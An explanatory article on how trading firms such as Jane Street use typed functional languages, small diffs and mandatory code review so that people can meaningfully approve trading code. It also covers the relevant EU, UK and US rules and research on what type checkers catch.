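# Typed Languages and Mandatory Code Review in Trading Firms: Making Code That Humans Can Approve

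## Why trading code is approved before it runs, and what makes approval a check

Professional trading in financial markets is now done mostly by computer programs. These programs read prices, decide whether to buy or sell, send orders to an exchange and track the firm's holdings, usually without a person confirming each trade. Instead, the people responsible for the trading approve each program before it starts to trade, and every later change to it.

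Some trading firms, of which Jane Street is the best documented, chose programming languages and working rules so that a colleague could understand trading code before approving its release. How well this works, and which faults it catches, matters to anyone who has to approve software that acts faster than a person can follow. The same question now arises for code that AI systems write.

### What an automated trading system does

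A market-making program offers to buy and sell the same share at the same time and earns the gap between the two prices. For example, if it estimates from the exchange's stream of prices that a share is worth about $50.00, it might offer to buy at $49.99 and sell at $50.01. When someone buys 100 shares from it, the program records that the firm holds 100 fewer and may raise its buying price a little to replace them. If the market moves, it cancels both offers and sends new ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's detailed rulebook for firms that trade using algorithms, distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which choose what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which then generate and submit the orders.

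The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* summarises guidance from the EU markets regulator, ESMA. Under that guidance, trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm sets at least one parameter of an order, such as its price or size, even if a person steps in before the order goes out. Using an algorithm only to route the order or process it afterwards does not count. ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as the exception.

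Nobody could approve these orders one at a time. If the program sends 200 orders a second and a careful person needs ten seconds to judge each one, an hour of trading would produce 720,000 orders. Judging them would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Even a single order would often be useless by the time someone approved it, because the price it was based on would have moved.

The European Commission's Regulation exempts algorithms from testing if they only make investment decisions and people execute the orders by non-automated means. In effect, the human check on the orders replaces the human check on the algorithm. Once an algorithm leads to execution, the exemption ends and a designated person must authorise the algorithm itself. Single trades still need approval in one case. Under the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, the British regulator's copy of the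 same rules, a firm may override its own automatic limits to send a blocked order, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk management function must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it.

The firm's automatic limits must block orders whose price, value or volume lies outside set bounds, cap the number of messages the firm sends, and switch a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Good limits arguably make it less important for anyone to read the trading code, but the limits are code too, and somebody has to approve them. A program can also lose money steadily while every order stays within bounds. When a fault does get past the limits, losses can build up quickly. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour in 2012 after a faulty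 release.

### One change, from writing to live trading

Code is text in a programming language, and programmers change it constantly. Suppose that the market-making program must never hold more than 1,000 shares. Before each purchase it adds the new order to the current holding and compares the total with the limit. A programmer notices that this ignores pending orders, the ones that the program has already sent but that nobody has yet accepted. She changes one line:

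```
- send the order if  holding + new_order <= limit
+ send the order if  holding + pending + new_order <= limit
```

This is a diff, which shows the line-by-line differences between two versions of the code. The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks its replacement.

Next she runs the compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can execute and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Some languages' compilers reject much more than others do. Her code passes because all the quantities are numbers of shares, and numbers can be added.

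The change still has a defect, because another part of the program computes `pending` as pending purchases minus pending sales. Suppose the firm holds 500 shares, with orders pending to buy 400 and sell 300, and the program is about to buy 200 more. It calculates 500 + 100 + 200 = 800 and sends the order. If all the purchases go through and none of the sales do, the firm ends up with 1,100 shares. The old line would also have sent this order, so the change doesn't help here. When pending sales exceed pending purchases, `pending` is negative, and the new line allows orders that the old one would have blocked.

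The diff then goes to a reviewer, a colleague who reads the change, asks questions, requests corrections and decides whether to approve it. Approval here means a named person's recorded consent to release the change. To a reviewer who reads only the two lines above, the change looks like a sensible improvement. To find the defect, the reviewer has to look up how the program computes `pending` and imagine the purchases going through before the sales.

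Firms test code before the review, after it, or both. A test runs the code on a prepared situation and compares the result with the expected one. The European Commission's Regulation requires firms to run the main tests in an environment separate from the one used for trading, and to check that the program interacts properly with the exchange's systems. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015), guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, recommends that people other than the developers do the testing. A test would catch our defect only if someone had thought to set up a case with pending orders on both sides.

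After approval, the firm compiles the code and installs the result on the machines that trade. Under the EU rules, it must first set limits on how many instruments the algorithm trades, on the price, value and number of its orders, on its positions, and on how many venues it reaches. FINRA likewise suggests a pilot of limited size where feasible. Once the program is live, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must watch it in real time, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, which the Regulation calls "kill functionality". Someone watching might see the holding reach 1,100, but the firm would already own the shares.

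### What the rules require of the approver

The binding American rule requires controls around trading programs but does not require anyone to read changes to their code. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced it as Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, or that give customers such access. They must establish, document and maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures reasonably designed, among other things, to limit their financial exposure. They must also regularly review whether the controls work, and periodic testing supports a yearly certification by the chief executive, as FINRA's *Market Access Rule* explains.

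FINRA's notice addresses code more directly, but the practices it lists are suggestions, and following them does not guarantee that a firm has met its legal duties. FINRA suggests that firms track new trading code and material changes to existing code, review test results, and set approval protocols that suit the scope of the change. It also suggests that they keep old versions retrievable and monitor whether staff follow the procedure. The phrase "code review" appears only once in the notice, though people sometimes cite it as guidance on the subject. It appears where FINRA says firms should keep a basic summary of each strategy, so that supervisors, compliance staff and regulators can understand its intended function without resorting, "as an initial matter, to direct code review". A supervisor therefore turns to the code when the summary is not enough. For the market maker above, the summary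 would state that the program never holds more than 1,000 shares, which is what the programmer intended but not what the code does. FINRA's topic page on algorithmic trading also sets out effective practices under headings taken from the notice.

The EU rules are the most explicit about approval. Article 5 of the European Commission's Regulation requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the deployment or substantial update of an algorithm that leads to order execution. Article 11 requires such a person to review any material change to the live environment beforehand, to a depth "proportionate to the magnitude of the proposed change". The firm must record when each material change to its trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what kind of change it was. It also needs enough staff with technical knowledge of its systems, while its compliance staff need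 only a general understanding of how the algorithms operate.

In the FCA's copy of the chapter, the articles on authorisation, testing and review have not changed since the start of 2021, and only Article 9, on the yearly self-assessment, has a recent amendment, dated 23 October 2025. In the EU, ESMA (2026) published a nonbinding supervisory briefing on 26 February 2026 to supplement the existing requirements. CMS reports that ESMA treats any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance posture as a material change. On that reading, the one-line change to the limit check is material. In the briefing, ESMA also asks firms to consider how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and states that algorithms should be explainable. These points concern AI inside the trading algorithm, not AI that writes ordinary trading code.

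### When approval is a real check

The EU rules come nearest to describing a real check, and even they leave open what the approver must have understood, or looked at, before signing. The working definition in this reference is stricter. It is not a legal standard, and no regulator has endorsed it. Approval is a real check when four conditions hold:

1. The reviewer can understand the change.
2. The reviewer would probably notice a serious fault in it.
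3. The reviewer can refuse, and sometimes does.
4. What the reviewer approves is what later runs.

Code is reviewable if a competent reader can work out its behaviour in the time available for review. The limit check is a borderline case because the line is plain but its meaning depends on a definition elsewhere. A clearer name, such as `pending_net`, might have been enough to prompt a reviewer to ask the right question.

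A reviewer can understand every symbol in a change and still miss the case that breaks it. Here he might know that `pending` nets purchases against sales but not think about the order in which they go through. That is why noticing faults is a separate condition. It includes the word "probably" because no reviewer catches everything. How high the probability should be depends on what the fault would cost and how much the later tests and limits would catch.

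A reviewer needs authority and time to refuse a change. The EU Regulation gives risk and compliance staff the authority to challenge those who run the algorithms, but only where the trading produces disorderly conditions or raises suspicions of market abuse, and by then the code is already live. A reviewer who has to pass a change by five o'clock because the desk wants it for the next day's opening has no such authority unless the firm grants it. The refusal rate is hard to interpret, since a long run of approvals may only mean that the programmers are careful. Requests for corrections should count as refusals too, because a reviewer who sends a change back twice and then approves it has done the job.

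The last condition, that the code that runs is the code that was approved, is the easiest to overlook. The author may edit the code after approval, or the release may bundle the approved change with others that nobody has read. One machine out of several may keep the old version. Behaviour also depends on settings outside the code, such as the figure of 1,000 in the limit check, so FINRA suggests that firms document and periodically review their risk-control settings. The four items in the EU record need not identify the exact version that went live.

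An approval can be signed without meeting any of these conditions. For example, a manager who does not program receives a form on Friday headed "limit check update, tests passed", which covers changes to forty files. Nobody at the firm can remember such a form being refused. He signs, and on Monday the firm installs a version that includes two corrections made over the weekend. The record gives the date, author, approver and nature of the change, so an inspector who read only the record would see nothing wrong with it.

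Such a signature still has some value because it makes a particular person answerable. He may ask more questions next time, and the programmers may be more careful. But this accountability works mainly after the loss, and it does nothing to stop Monday's release.

Jane Street and similar firms rely on four practices that are relevant to these conditions, though much of the evidence that they help in trading comes from the firms themselves. They write in strongly typed functional languages, which build programs mostly out of functions that compute results from inputs, and whose compilers check a label, or type, on every value before the program runs. They require several reviewers, so that a release does not depend on one person's attention. They keep each change small enough to read properly. They also make invariants explicit, which are statements that must hold wherever the program relies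 on them. The market maker's invariant might be that its holding stays within the limit even if every pending purchase goes through and no pending sale does. A reviewer with that statement beside the diff would have had a good chance of catching the fault.

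## Writing code that reviewers can read

Senior traders at Jane Street were reading the firm's code before the firm had settled on a programming language. The company, which trades with its own money and works largely as a market maker, started in 2000 with three employees. Its early core trading systems were Excel spreadsheets with programs written in VBA, Excel's built-in language. Yaron Minsky, who later introduced the typed functional language OCaml there, recalls in *OCaml For the Masses* (2011) that a couple of the most senior traders, including a founder, committed to reading every line of the core systems before it went into production.

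In 2008, several partners still personally reviewed almost every line of the core trading code, according to *Caml trading* (Minsky and Weeks, 2008). Some of them had minimal training in programming, and one had seriously used only Visual Basic before OCaml. As partners, they had the authority to refuse a release, but whether they could understand the code depended on how the programmers had written it.

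### From spreadsheets to OCaml

The VBA suited these readers well enough. In a later Jane Street talk, *Jane and the Compiler*, Minsky calls it "thuddingly concrete" but really easy to understand, and says people reviewed it carefully. Minsky and Weeks complain, however, that it was too slow, that nobody could change it with much confidence, and that programmers had copied and pasted large parts of it within and between systems.

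The first attempt to replace the VBA code failed partly because people could not read the result. Minsky's two accounts differ on the language. In 2008 he and Weeks wrote of experiments with C#, while in 2011 he wrote that the firm began a rewrite in Java in 2003 and eventually abandoned it. C# and Java organise programs in much the same way. In both accounts, the complaint was that readers could not tell which code a given line would run. Minsky adds that the Java was far harder to read than the VBA.

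Minsky joined in 2002 to research trading strategies part-time, and used OCaml because he knew it from graduate school and expected to throw the code away soon. He ended up writing 80,000 lines, which he now describes as terrible. In 2005 the firm chose OCaml for another rewrite of its core trading systems. It had a prototype in three months and was trading on it three months later. About ten people wrote OCaml there in 2006, and from 2010 the firm taught it to its traders.

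So readability explains why Jane Street gave up on one language and was pleased with another, but not why it chose to try OCaml. Minsky and Weeks think Haskell or Erlang, two other functional languages, would have been plausible choices. The VBA also shows that careful people can write readable code in an unfashionable language. The firm wanted code as easy to follow as the VBA, without the copying and the slowness.

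### What made the code easier to review

Minsky and Weeks think a code reviewer's main job is to put together an informal proof that the code does the right thing. The features they praise in OCaml either shorten that proof or let the compiler do part of it.

They begin with brevity, and above all with avoiding repetition. Suppose a programmer has written the limit check once for each stock:

```
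let ford_ok   = ford_held   + ford_order   <= limit
let pfizer_ok = pfizer_held + pfizer_order <= limit
let shell_ok  = shell_held  + pfizer_order <= limit
let tesla_ok  = tesla_held  + tesla_order  <= limit
```

The third line adds the wrong order. It is easy to miss, because after two lines the reader assumes that he knows the rest. Minsky and Weeks report that people gloss over repeats in this way and miss bugs. They also point out that when the code changes, somebody has to remember to change every copy. The alternative is to write the rule once and apply it to every stock in a list:

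```
let within_limit stock = held stock + order stock <= limit
let all_ok = List.for_all within_limit stocks
```

Here `List.for_all` takes another function, `within_limit`, and checks that it holds for each stock. Most current languages can do this in some form, so the gain over VBA is larger than the gain over Python. In 2011, Minsky compared OCaml with Java using a small program for evaluating logical expressions. Adding one more kind of expression took two short lines in OCaml and eight in Java. Java has since gained more compact ways to define such types, so the gap is probably smaller now. Minsky also concedes that brevity has limits, since nobody would gain from one-letter function names.

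Jane Street also labels a function's inputs when several have the same type. Compare two ways of calling the same function:

```
send_order 50 100
send_order ~price:50 ~quantity:100
```

A reader of the unlabelled call cannot tell whether the firm is buying 100 shares at $50 or 50 shares at $100, and the compiler would accept the numbers in either order. With the labels, the reader can tell without opening another file.

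**Values that do not change.** In many languages a variable is a box whose contents any later line may replace. In OCaml a name normally stands for one fixed value, and a programmer who wants a box has to ask for it with a word such as `ref`:

```
let limit = 1000
let limit = ref 1000
```

Suppose the program writes an order to its log and then compares the order with the limit. If the programmer defined the limit in the first way, the reviewer knows that logging cannot have changed it. With the second definition, he has to read the logging function, and whatever it calls, to make sure that nothing overwrites the box. Jane Street still uses plenty of changeable values, and a trading program could hardly work without them, because its holdings change with every trade. But they are the exception and the code marks them, so a reviewer knows which values to check for changes.

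**Errors that show in the type.** A program that receives the text "1000" has to turn it into a number, and sometimes the text will be "1,000" or "n/a". OCaml's standard function for this raises an exception when it fails, which means that it abandons the normal course of the program and jumps to whatever code has offered to handle the problem, or stops the program if none has. Minsky and Weeks prefer a version that returns the failure as an ordinary result. They compare the two descriptions, which a programmer can read without opening either function:

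```
val int_of_string : string -> int
val int_of_string : string -> [ `Ok of int | `Invalid ]
```

The upper line promises a whole number for any text, which is untrue. The lower line lists both outcomes, so code that calls the function has to separate them before it can use the number:

```
match int_of_string text with
| `Ok quantity -> send quantity
| `Invalid     -> reject text
```

A reviewer can see what happens to bad input and judge whether rejecting it is right. This depends on the firm's conventions, because a function's type in OCaml does not show whether the function may raise an exception. Jane Street still uses exceptions occasionally, so a function whose return type is a number may raise an exception instead of returning one.

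**No inheritance.** This was what most disturbed the partners when they read C#. In C# and Java, programmers group code into classes, and one class can inherit from another, taking over its behaviour and replacing parts of it. In Java, it might look like this:

```
class Sizer                       { int size(Quote q) { return 100; } }
class CautiousSizer extends Sizer { int size(Quote q) { return 50; } }

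void trade(Sizer sizer, Quote q)  { sendOrder(sizer.size(q)); }
```

Does `trade` order 100 shares or 50? It depends on which kind of `Sizer` the program hands over while it is running, and the last line does not show that. Worse for a reviewer, somebody may add a third class next month in another file. That changes what `trade` can do, yet `trade` itself does not appear in the diff. In OCaml as Jane Street writes it, the line would more likely name the code it uses:

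```
let trade quote = send_order (Cautious_sizer.size quote)
```

`Cautious_sizer` is a module, a named unit of code, so the reviewer opens it and reads one function. According to Minsky and Weeks, the difference is that their reviewers can reason from what is fixed in the program's text rather than from what happens when it runs. OCaml has classes and inheritance, but the firm almost never uses classes and never uses inheritance.

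The rule is less clear-cut than it sounds, because a function that takes another function as an input raises the same difficulty. If `trade` received its sizing rule as an input, the reviewer would again have to find the code that supplied it. OCaml later gained first-class modules, which let a running program choose among modules, and Minsky is enthusiastic about them in the Jane Street talk. The firm had a system that computed the fair value of a security from many components, and the code connecting them had become so tangled that people were afraid to extend it. A rewrite with first-class modules fixed that, though it probably also made it harder, at some points, to tell from the text alone which module would run. The firm seems to have judged that this was easier on readers than the old tangled code.

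The remaining two items on the 2008 list are pattern matching, in which the compiler checks that a case analysis covers every case, and using types to do as much of the reviewer's proof as possible. Minsky and Weeks sum up the second as "make illegal states unrepresentable". Both items depend on what a type checker can guarantee.

Minsky and Weeks also admit that fast code is sometimes less readable. The OCaml compiler of the time did little to speed up the code that people found clearest, so programmers who cared about speed duplicated code, packed data together by hand and avoided the features that made the language pleasant. A trading system may receive tens of thousands of market updates a second, and a few milliseconds can make a substantial difference to profit. Faults repeat fastest in the code closest to the exchange, where programmers also have the most reason to give up clarity.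 Jane Street has since built its own extended version of the compiler, OxCaml. The blogger sarthak2143, in *why you should learn ocaml*, quotes the firm's description of it as a laboratory for making OCaml better at "performance-oriented programming", which suggests that the problem persisted.

### Why other finance firms chose typed functional languages

Jane Street is unusual in tying its choice of language so closely to code review. Barclays, the British bank, began using Haskell for exotic options, which are contracts whose payout follows a custom formula, such as the best return among several shares. Before that, according to *Going functional on exotic trades* (Frankau, Spinellis and colleagues, 2008), staff either wrote out each trade by hand as a large graph of calculations or waited months for the IT department to release a standard template for that type of trade. The team wanted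 a small language in which it could describe a trade once and then have software price it, draw its input form and list its payment dates. Functional languages are good for building other languages, and the team wanted one with strong typing and many users. It thought that strong typing caught slips and made developers plan more carefully. It picked Haskell because one member already knew it, and thought that a relative of OCaml would have worked equally well.

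At Barclays, a risk management team checked each payout function against the term sheet, the document that describes the option in prose and formulas. Most of the team could not read Haskell but could read mathematics, so the system turned each trade description into a set of equations, which Jane Street's system did not do. A person who approves the equations is trusting the program that produced them, and a fault in that program could make a wrong trade look right. As a partial safeguard, the team could also have the system output the trade in a form that a separate pricing engine would run, and compare the prices.

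Standard Chartered, another British bank, has the largest of these systems, written in Mu, its own dialect of Haskell. José Pedro Magalhães, who leads one of the teams, explains in Serokell's interview *Haskell in Production* that the bank wanted to connect its existing C++ system and private scripting language for Excel to a proper functional language. It also wanted to store functions and send them between machines, which the standard Haskell compiler did not allow. Its core library had more than 6.5 million lines. Magalhães considers static typing a great advantage in a large and varied team, which includes financial modellers and some traders, but he does not mention review as a reason for choosing Mu. Over a hundred people write functional code at the bank, according to its report *Functional Programming in Financial Markets* (2024).

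LexiFi, which sells software for managing derivative contracts, chose OCaml over a related language, SML/NJ, mainly because OCaml connected well to existing C libraries and worked with standard build tools, according to *Modeling Language for Finance*, a company profile on OCaml's website. The company credits OCaml with keeping its code easy to read over two decades, but only in hindsight.

At both Barclays and Jane Street, clearer code also led people to attempt harder things. Early trade scripts at Barclays ran to about 30 lines, and the larger ones later reached about 200. Staff had struggled with hand-built trades of a few hundred nodes (individual steps in the calculation) but were soon building trades with 30,000. Minsky and Weeks likewise report strategies that Jane Street could not have contemplated before. If clearer code leads a firm to write more complex programs, they can be as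 hard to review as the old ones, so its reviewers may see no benefit.

Most of the industry does not use these languages. Minsky and Weeks described Wall Street as running on C, C++, Java, C#, Perl and VBA, and a later trade-press article, *Functional programming reaches for stardom in finance*, still called imperative languages dominant. In an imperative language, a program is mainly a sequence of instructions that change stored values. Many successful trading firms write in C++, Java or Python today, so a typed functional language is not necessary for making money in the markets, though profits are weak evidence of how well a firm reviews its code.

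All the accounts of finance firms in this section are self-reports, and none has a comparison group. Minsky introduced OCaml at Jane Street and managed the switch, and his speaker biography for *Caml Trading* (Minsky, 2014) lists him as chair of the steering committee of the Commercial Users of Functional Programming. The accounts also help with recruiting. He and Weeks call the pool of talented OCaml programmers probably the best thing about the language, and a Standard Chartered job advert, *Haskell jobs with Standard Chartered, various locations*, sends applicants to the bank's 2024 report. The accounts may still be accurate, and Minsky is frank about his own bad code. But when Jane Street rewrote its systems in 2005, it changed the language, hired new people and had five years' experience of what the systems needed to do, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from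 OCaml. Firms that tried a functional language and dropped it have also had less reason to publish.

### What experiments found about types and understanding

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of types, though not in trading or with OCaml. The most useful come from Stefan Hanenberg's group at the University of Duisburg-Essen, which compared Java with Groovy. A programmer can write nearly the same program in both languages, but the group's Groovy code left out the type labels, so mistakes such as calling a method that an object doesn't have turned up only when the program ran.

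Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Static Type Systems (Sometimes) have a Positive Impact on the Usability*, timed 27 volunteers from two universities on five tasks that used unfamiliar, undocumented code. Each volunteer did the tasks in both Java, which is statically typed, and Groovy, which is dynamically typed, with half starting in each language. The researchers had expected static types to do no harm, but participants were faster with them on three tasks and slower on two. When the researchers looked for an explanation afterwards, they found that static types seemed to help most on tasks that involved many types or complicated ones. On simple tasks, people using static types worked more systematically, which took time and brought little benefit.

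*An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues, 2013) reports a companion experiment that tested 33 participants on three kinds of work. People with static types were significantly faster at using undocumented classes and fixing type errors. There was no significant difference for semantic errors, where the types all match but the program does the wrong thing. People without static types also tended to look through more files, and the researchers suspect that this explains some of the extra time they took. A reviewer who has to work out what `pending` means does the same kind of searching.

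Hanenberg and colleagues review other experiments with equally mixed results. Lutz Prechelt and Walter Tichy had 34 people solve two tasks in two versions of C. Both versions had type labels, but only one compiler checked them on function calls. Checking made people faster on one task and made no significant difference on the other. In a longer study by Hanenberg, 49 people each spent about 27 hours on two tasks. Those without static types finished the smaller task faster, and there was no significant difference on the larger one.

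Applying these results to Jane Street's partners is a stretch, because the participants were writing or repairing code, not reviewing it. In the companion experiment they could use a set of tests to check whether they had finished, while a reviewer has to judge when he has understood enough. The benefit for undocumented code may also depend on programmers writing the types down, and OCaml code is short partly because the compiler infers many types. Jane Street's readers still see types in each module's interface, which lists what the module offers to the rest of the program, but often not in the code that implements it.

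Semantic errors matter most in review because the compiler has already caught the type errors. The faulty limit check was a semantic error, and the compiler accepted it. It would have caught the error only if the programmer had given net and gross pending quantities different types, so that adding the wrong one was a type error.

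## What a type checker guarantees in trading code

Minsky and Weeks try to encode as much of the reviewer's informal proof as they can in the types, so that the compiler checks those steps and the reviewer can skip them. Skipping them is safe only if the reviewer knows exactly what a successful compile guarantees.

### What holds in every run

A type checker is sound if no program it accepts can apply an operation to the wrong kind of value. More exactly, if the checker gives an expression the type `int`, then every value the expression produces, in any run of the program, is a whole number. The expression may also produce no value, because the program loops forever or raises an exception.

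The standard proof of soundness follows the program one step at a time. For example, `500 + 200 <= 1000` has the type `bool`, meaning true or false. The computer does the addition and gets `700 <= 1000`, then does the comparison and gets `true`, and both results are also of type `bool`. The proof establishes two facts about every accepted expression. First, unless the expression is already a finished value, it always has a next step, so the computer never gets stuck trying to add 500 to "n/a". (Raising an exception counts as a step.) Second, no step changes the expression's type. Each step therefore produces another accepted expression, so both facts hold for the whole run, however long it is.

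A test covers only the cases that someone thought to try. On most current machines an OCaml integer has 63 bits, so a function of two integers has 2^126 possible inputs, or about 85 followed by 36 zeros. No firm could test them all, but a sound type checker guarantees the type of the result for every one, including inputs that first occur on a day unlike any in the firm's records.

What it settles is modest, though. This function compiles:

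```
let within_limit holding order = true
```

An order check can pass the type checker, returning a `bool` for every holding and every order, and still approve every order. Soundness also allows exceptions. If a market-making program divides a whole number by zero, OCaml raises an exception, and the program can stop halfway through cancelling its offers without breaking a type rule. Researchers have proved soundness for models of OCaml's core, but not for the compiler itself, which can have bugs. Compiler bugs are probably a much smaller worry for a trading firm than its own mistakes.

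### Making illegal states unrepresentable

Minsky and Weeks's maxim means that if some combination of values would be an error, the programmer should choose types in which nobody can write that combination down. Suppose that a program tracks each order with three yes/no flags:

```
type status = { acknowledged : bool; filled : bool; cancelled : bool }
```

Three flags give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If the exchange always acknowledges an order before filling or cancelling it, only four of them make sense.

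| acknowledged | filled | cancelled | meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | sent, no reply yet |
| yes | no | no | waiting at the exchange |
| yes | yes | no | filled |
| yes | no | yes | cancelled |
| no | yes | no | impossible |
| no | no | yes | impossible |
| no | yes | yes | impossible |
| yes | yes | yes | impossible |

The compiler does not prevent the states in the last four rows. If the exchange fills an order just as the program asks to cancel it, code that sets `cancelled` without checking `filled` leaves both flags true. The code that adds up the holdings might check `filled` first and count the shares, while the code behind the trader's screen checks `cancelled` first and leaves them out. To know whether both flags can be true at once, a reviewer of either piece has to find every line that sets them.

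A variant, a type whose values each take one of a fixed list of forms, removes the question:

```
type status = Sent | Acknowledged | Filled | Cancelled
```

An order now has exactly one of four statuses, and a programmer cannot write the impossible combinations. A status can also carry data specific to it. `Filled of float` would store the fill price, whereas with flags every order would need a price field, even one that has not traded.

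The careless code can still replace `Filled` with `Cancelled`, which makes the shares disappear from both the holdings and the screen. Rules about the order of events, such as which status may follow another, usually need tests or a formal proof.

Code that uses a variant says what to do for each form. This function works out how many shares of an order may still trade, which the limit check needs to know:

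```
let open_shares status quantity =
  match status with
  | Sent | Acknowledged -> quantity
  | Filled | Cancelled  -> 0
```

Now the firm starts trading on an exchange that fills orders in pieces, and a programmer adds a fifth form, `Partially_filled of int`, which holds the number of shares traded so far. When she compiles the program, she gets a list like this one, slightly shortened:

```
exposure.ml, line 2: this pattern-matching is not exhaustive.
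  Here is an example of a case that is not matched: Partially_filled _
cancel.ml, line 18: this pattern-matching is not exhaustive.
  Here is an example of a case that is not matched: Partially_filled _
screen.ml, line 41: this pattern-matching is not exhaustive.
  Here is an example of a case that is not matched: Partially_filled _
```

Each entry is a case analysis that she has to update, and anyone who adds the form, whether a person or an AI system, gets the same list. With flags, she would have added a fourth flag, doubling the combinations to sixteen, and the compiler would have reported nothing. In `open_shares`, the right new line is `| Partially_filled filled -> quantity - filled`. The compiler would also accept the incorrect `| Partially_filled _ -> 0`, but that line would appear in the diff, where a reviewer could question it.

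Two habits can spoil this. OCaml's standard compiler reports a missing case as a warning and still builds the program, which raises an exception if that case ever comes up. So the firm needs a build setting that turns the warning into an error. The other is the catch-all case, an underscore that matches every form not yet listed:

```
  | Sent | Acknowledged -> quantity
  | _                   -> 0
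```

The catch-all case was correct while there were four forms. After the programmer adds the fifth, it still covers every form, so the compiler reports nothing and `open_shares` returns 0 for a partly filled order. Suppose the limit is 1,000 shares and the exchange has filled 100 shares of an order to buy 1,000. The program holds 100 shares, counts no open purchases and calculates that it can buy 900 more. If it orders those 900 and both orders fill completely, it ends up with 1,900. The faulty line is not in the diff because nobody changed `open_shares`. Minsky and Weeks say that Jane Street's coding practices avoid catch-all cases.

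### Types that prevent particular mistakes

In Minsky and Weeks's example of an order, the price is a decimal number and the quantity a whole number, so code that swaps them does not compile. Two quantities get no such protection. To prevent the market maker's original fault, the programmer could give gross and net pending shares separate types:

```
type gross = Gross of int
type net   = Net of int

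let within_limit holding (Gross pending) order limit =
  holding + pending + order <= limit
```

Passing a `Net` value to this function is a type error. Someone could still write `Gross (buys - sells)`, but a reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing the mistake because the wrong formula is right next to the word `Gross`. The shorter definition `type gross = int` would not work, because it only gives `int` a second name and OCaml accepts the two interchangeably.

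Labelled inputs also prevent swaps, but they are weaker than separate types because the label is attached to the function's input rather than to the value. If both quantities are plain whole numbers, `~gross_pending:pending_net` compiles.

A private type prevents code from creating a value without checking it. The module that defines the type might have this interface:

```
type quantity = private Quantity of int
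val create : int -> quantity option
```

Here `create` returns a `quantity` if the number is between 1 and 50,000, say, and `None` otherwise. Other code can read the number inside a `quantity`, but only this module can make a `quantity`. After reading `create` once, a reviewer knows that no order using this type, anywhere in the program, can be for -300 shares.

Phantom types guard against using a value too early. Minsky and Weeks mention them as a way to keep track of which checks a piece of data has been through, and an order could use them like this:

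```
type checked
type unchecked
type 'stage order

val risk_check : unchecked order -> checked order option
val send       : checked order -> unit
```

The word before `order` is called "phantom" because it exists only during compilation, and the stored data are the same whichever word is used. If a programmer forgets the risk check and passes a new order straight to `send`, the program does not compile. The type records that the check took place, but it does not guarantee that the order is safe. Two orders for 600 shares could each pass against a limit of 1,000 before either is sent, and together they would exceed it.

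### What still compiles

Minsky and Weeks's example order is to buy 1,200 IBM shares at $38.59, which comes to $46,308. If someone types 12,000 instead, the order comes to $463,080 and the code still compiles. The private type above would also accept it, because 12,000 is under its cap.

A wrong formula also passes if its result has the right type. Here are two ways to estimate a share's value from the best buying and selling prices, in OCaml's notation for decimal arithmetic, which adds a dot to each operator:

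```
let fair_value bid ask = (bid +. ask) /. 2.
let fair_value bid ask = bid +. ask /. 2.
```

With prices of $49.99 and $50.01, the upper line gives $50.00. The lower line halves only the selling price and gives about $75, so a market maker relying on it would offer to pay roughly $25 too much per share.

A type checker can't check the settings a program reads when it runs, because compilation has already finished. Jane Street generated code from its type definitions to convert text into OCaml values. Such a converter rejects an order whose direction is "Byu", but only while the program is running, and it would accept a limit of 10000 where the firm meant 1000.

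Then there are escape hatches, the features that let a programmer bypass the type checker. OCaml's bluntest one is a function called `Obj.magic`, which gives any value any type:

```
let limit : int = Obj.magic "1000"
```

This compiles, and the program then treats the text's memory address as the limit. That address is probably an enormous number, so the limit check would pass almost anything. Soundness holds only for programs that avoid such features or use them correctly. Some are less conspicuous than `Obj.magic`. OCaml's built-in tool for reading saved data relies on the programmer to state the right type, and Minsky and Weeks warn that a wrong guess can crash the program. OCaml also doesn't check that the type declared for a C function is correct. Jane Street needed C and C++ libraries to read market data from vendors, so prices entered its systems through these unchecked calls. A firm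 can still search its code for such escape hatches and require extra reviewers wherever they appear.

### How many bugs types catch

*To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) provides the most direct measurement. JavaScript, the main language of web pages, does not check types before a program runs, and it converts numbers into text without warning. In one of the paper's examples, a function meant to add two numbers receives 3 and the text "0" and returns "30".

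The researchers drew 400 fixed bugs at random from 398 public JavaScript projects on GitHub. They took the code from just before each fix, added type labels around the faulty lines, and ran two type checkers for JavaScript, Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript. The labels also had to fit the correct program, so that an error caused by a wrong label wouldn't count as detecting the bug. Each checker reported an error on 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 18.5%. Together they caught 63.

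Gao and colleagues consider 15% an underestimate. Their sample contains only bugs that reached a public project, so it leaves out mistakes that a checker would have caught before the code was shared. Both checkers are also weaker than OCaml's, and TypeScript's designers chose not to make it sound. TypeScript 2.0 added an option that stops a variable from being `null`, meaning that it holds nothing, unless the programmer allows it. With this option, TypeScript caught 22 more bugs, an increase of 58%. OCaml has always worked that way. On the other hand, the researchers had seen each fix and knew where to put the labels. Their figure assumes a project that had already labelled its code thoroughly and whose programmers acted on every error.

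78% of the bugs that neither checker caught were failures to do what the specification required. Netting purchases against sales in `pending` would be one such failure. Text with the wrong content, such as a mistaken web address, was the second-largest single category.

Later researchers have interpreted the same result in opposite ways. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026), a study of bugs in TypeScript projects, cites it as an estimate that TypeScript could prevent about 15% of JavaScript bugs. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026), an eye-tracking study, cites what is evidently the same 60 out of 400 as evidence that neither checker was particularly effective. Both also cite Bogner and Merkel, who found that TypeScript code scored better than JavaScript on measures of quality but was not significantly less prone to bugs.

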